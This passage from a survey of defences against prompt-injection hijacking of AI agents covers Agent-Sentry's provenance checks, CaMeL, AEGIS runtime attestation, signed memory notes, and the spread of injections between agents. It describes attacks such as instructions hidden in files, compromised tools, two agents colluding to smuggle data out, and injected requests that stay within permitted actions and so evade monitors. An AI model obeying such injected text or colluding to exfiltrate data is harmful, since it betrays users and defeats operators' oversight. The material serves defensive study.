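These rates describe how agents behave in general, so a checker needs a record of a particular run to judge whether someone hijacked it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records where the agent got each value it passes to a tool. A value might come from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the user's own contacts, or from something an outsider could have written.

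Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The agent takes the account number from the file, which an outsider may have written. That would be suspicious in many cases, but here the user asked for it. Agent-Sentry handles such cases in three stages:

1. A small classifier compares the proposed action with earlier harmless and hijacked runs, looking at the order of actions and the origin of each value but not at the meaning of the text.
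2. If the classifier is unsure, Agent-Sentry checks whether sensitive values, such as the account number, are on an approved list and come from a trusted source.
3. If the case is still unclear, a language model compares the action with the user's request and decides.

The first stage settled 96.1% of decisions in the main test, and only 3.1% reached the language model. This is useful because an attacker may be able to mislead a language model with the same kind of text that hijacked the agent.

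The results depend heavily on how familiar the tasks are. The last two columns below assume that one run in a hundred is hijacked.

| Tasks | Hijacked runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked | Chance that a run it passed was hijacked | Chance that a run it blocked was hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those it learned from | 96.8% | 3.6% | 0.03% | 21% |
| From task collections it hadn't seen | 90.9% | 35.6% | 0.14% | 2.5% |

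A pass is therefore good evidence that a run was not hijacked, even on unfamiliar tasks, where it cuts the risk to about a seventh of what it was. But an operator who had to investigate more than a third of harmless runs would probably turn the system off. A version with handwritten patterns in the first stage did better on the unfamiliar tasks, blocking 95.0% of hijacked runs and only 20.9% of harmless ones.

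Agent-Sentry is also partly circular, because it relies on the agent to report where each value came from. Sequeira and Iqbal reduce the risk with checks, such as whether a value attributed to the user's request appears there. They acknowledge that the method still depends on the agent's reports. A harness that tracked the text itself would give stronger evidence.

Another design, CaMeL, tries to keep instructions and data apart. One model plans the work from the user's request, while a second, isolated model handles outside text. This protection makes the agent considerably less useful. In Sequeira and Iqbal's comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs. Matsuoka reports a better figure from CaMeL's own evaluation, where it completed 67% of tasks in one benchmark.

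### Attesting behaviour with AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* applies attestation to what an agent does while it runs. Its system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers, where an agent normally works with all its user's permissions. Before a job starts, the operator sets out a profile of which files, network addresses and tools the task allows, and how much data. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job, so that nobody can substitute a looser one.

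While the agent works, a monitor in the operating system records the files it opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Once a second, AEGIS signs this record and sends it to a verifier on the same computing cluster. The verifier compares the record with the profile. If the agent has broken a rule, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to shared files, or suspend or end the job.

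The researchers tested four attacks:

- instructions hidden in shared files;
- instructions left behind by another user's job on the same machine;
- a compromised tool;
- two agents cooperating to smuggle data out.

AEGIS caught each of the four attacks in all three trials, after about half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had leaked, easily enough for a password. Conventional file or network monitoring tools caught at most two of the four.

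AEGIS raised no alarms during 42 harmless actions. That's encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if AEGIS raised false alarms on 7% of harmless actions, it would get through 42 of them without an alarm about one time in twenty. Detection also relied partly on recognizing known injection wording. In simulated tests without that feature, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks.

How much the evidence can show depends on the profile. If the profile for a debugging job includes every project the user belongs to, an agent that enters the wrong project breaks no rule. The library agent's profile would be short, since the agent only searches the catalogue and writes notes. A record of its file and network activity could show that it did nothing else, but not whether its answers were true.

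### Signing the agent's notes

Matsuoka recommends recording a hash or signature for an approved copy of the agent's memory, which makes direct edits to the stored notes detectable. Whether it also detects false notes depends on who signs them. A harness that signs every note automatically protects false notes along with true ones, as Omega does. If a librarian reads each note before signing it, the signature shows that a person approved the content.

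The library could manage that by keeping new notes in a queue and loading only the signed ones, though the agent then couldn't use what it learned in the morning until someone had reviewed it. An agent that writes thousands of notes a day would need automatic rules instead. Matsuoka suggests recording the origin and author of each note, letting notes from less trusted sources expire, and never letting outside text create a note that grants permission. A rule that one visitor's statements can't enter another visitor's context would block the planted note about fines.

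### Hijacked agents that take only permitted actions

The main objection to monitoring is that a hijacked agent may never do anything forbidden. *AgentAntibody* (2026) includes 200 test cases built around this problem, 160 of them attacks. In each attack, the injected request fits the user's broad goal and uses the same tool as the legitimate task, but it crosses a boundary the user never stated. For example, a finance agent that makes payments might receive an injected request to pay a new recipient or an unusual amount. A monitor that only checks whether the agent may make payments would let the request through.

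Records of origin help with some of these cases, since they can show that the new recipient came from an email, not the user. They help less when the user has told the agent to take the details from the email. Sequeira and Iqbal say, for example, that their system won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one except for the account number. The operator would need a rule from outside the conversation, such as requiring a person to approve every new recipient.

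Nearly every attack on the library agent changes only what it writes, because its job is to answer questions. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude such attacks, so Agent-Sentry would not examine a false answer about fines. The library would have to check the content, for example by comparing any opening hours, fines or web addresses in a reply with its official list before the visitor sees them. That works for facts the library has written down, but not for a misleading book recommendation.

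### What changes when the agent has no credentials

Lacking credentials does limit the damage. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' attack scenarios involve actions such as stealing keys, creating administrator accounts or corrupting software, and the library agent has neither the keys nor the tools for these. The library also has no secrets to replace after an attack, whereas the operator of an agent with credentials must replace every secret the agent could reach.

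But Gong and colleagues' attack, which makes an agent give nearly correct answers, works even if the agent has no credentials, because the attacker only has to change what the agent tells people. MINJA also works without credentials, as long as the agent accepts queries and remembers things.

An agent without credentials can also pass an attack on to one that has them. Suppose the library agent forwards renewal requests to a second agent that can change visitors' accounts. If the first agent copies an injected sentence into its message, that sentence may hijack the second. Matsuoka notes that an agent can spread an attack this way without being able to carry it out, so its operator may see nothing wrong.

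Matsuoka uses invented numbers to show how such links matter in a larger network. Take one group of well-connected agents and another of more isolated ones. Each entry below is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before someone removes it. The first row is for an infected agent in the connected group and the second for one in the isolated group, while the columns show which group the new infections are in:

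$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average (0.75 or 0.45). With both groups together, it grows by about 9% per generation, since the largest eigenvalue of $B$ is 1.092. When both within-group numbers are below 1, the links between the groups are enough to cause growth if their product exceeds a threshold:

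$$0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22 \;>\; (1 - 0.75)(1 - 0.45) = 0.1375.$$

Halving either link would reduce the product to 0.11, and the infection would die out. The library could weaken its own link by having its agent send renewal requests as a form with a book number and a date, which leaves little room for an attacker's sentence.
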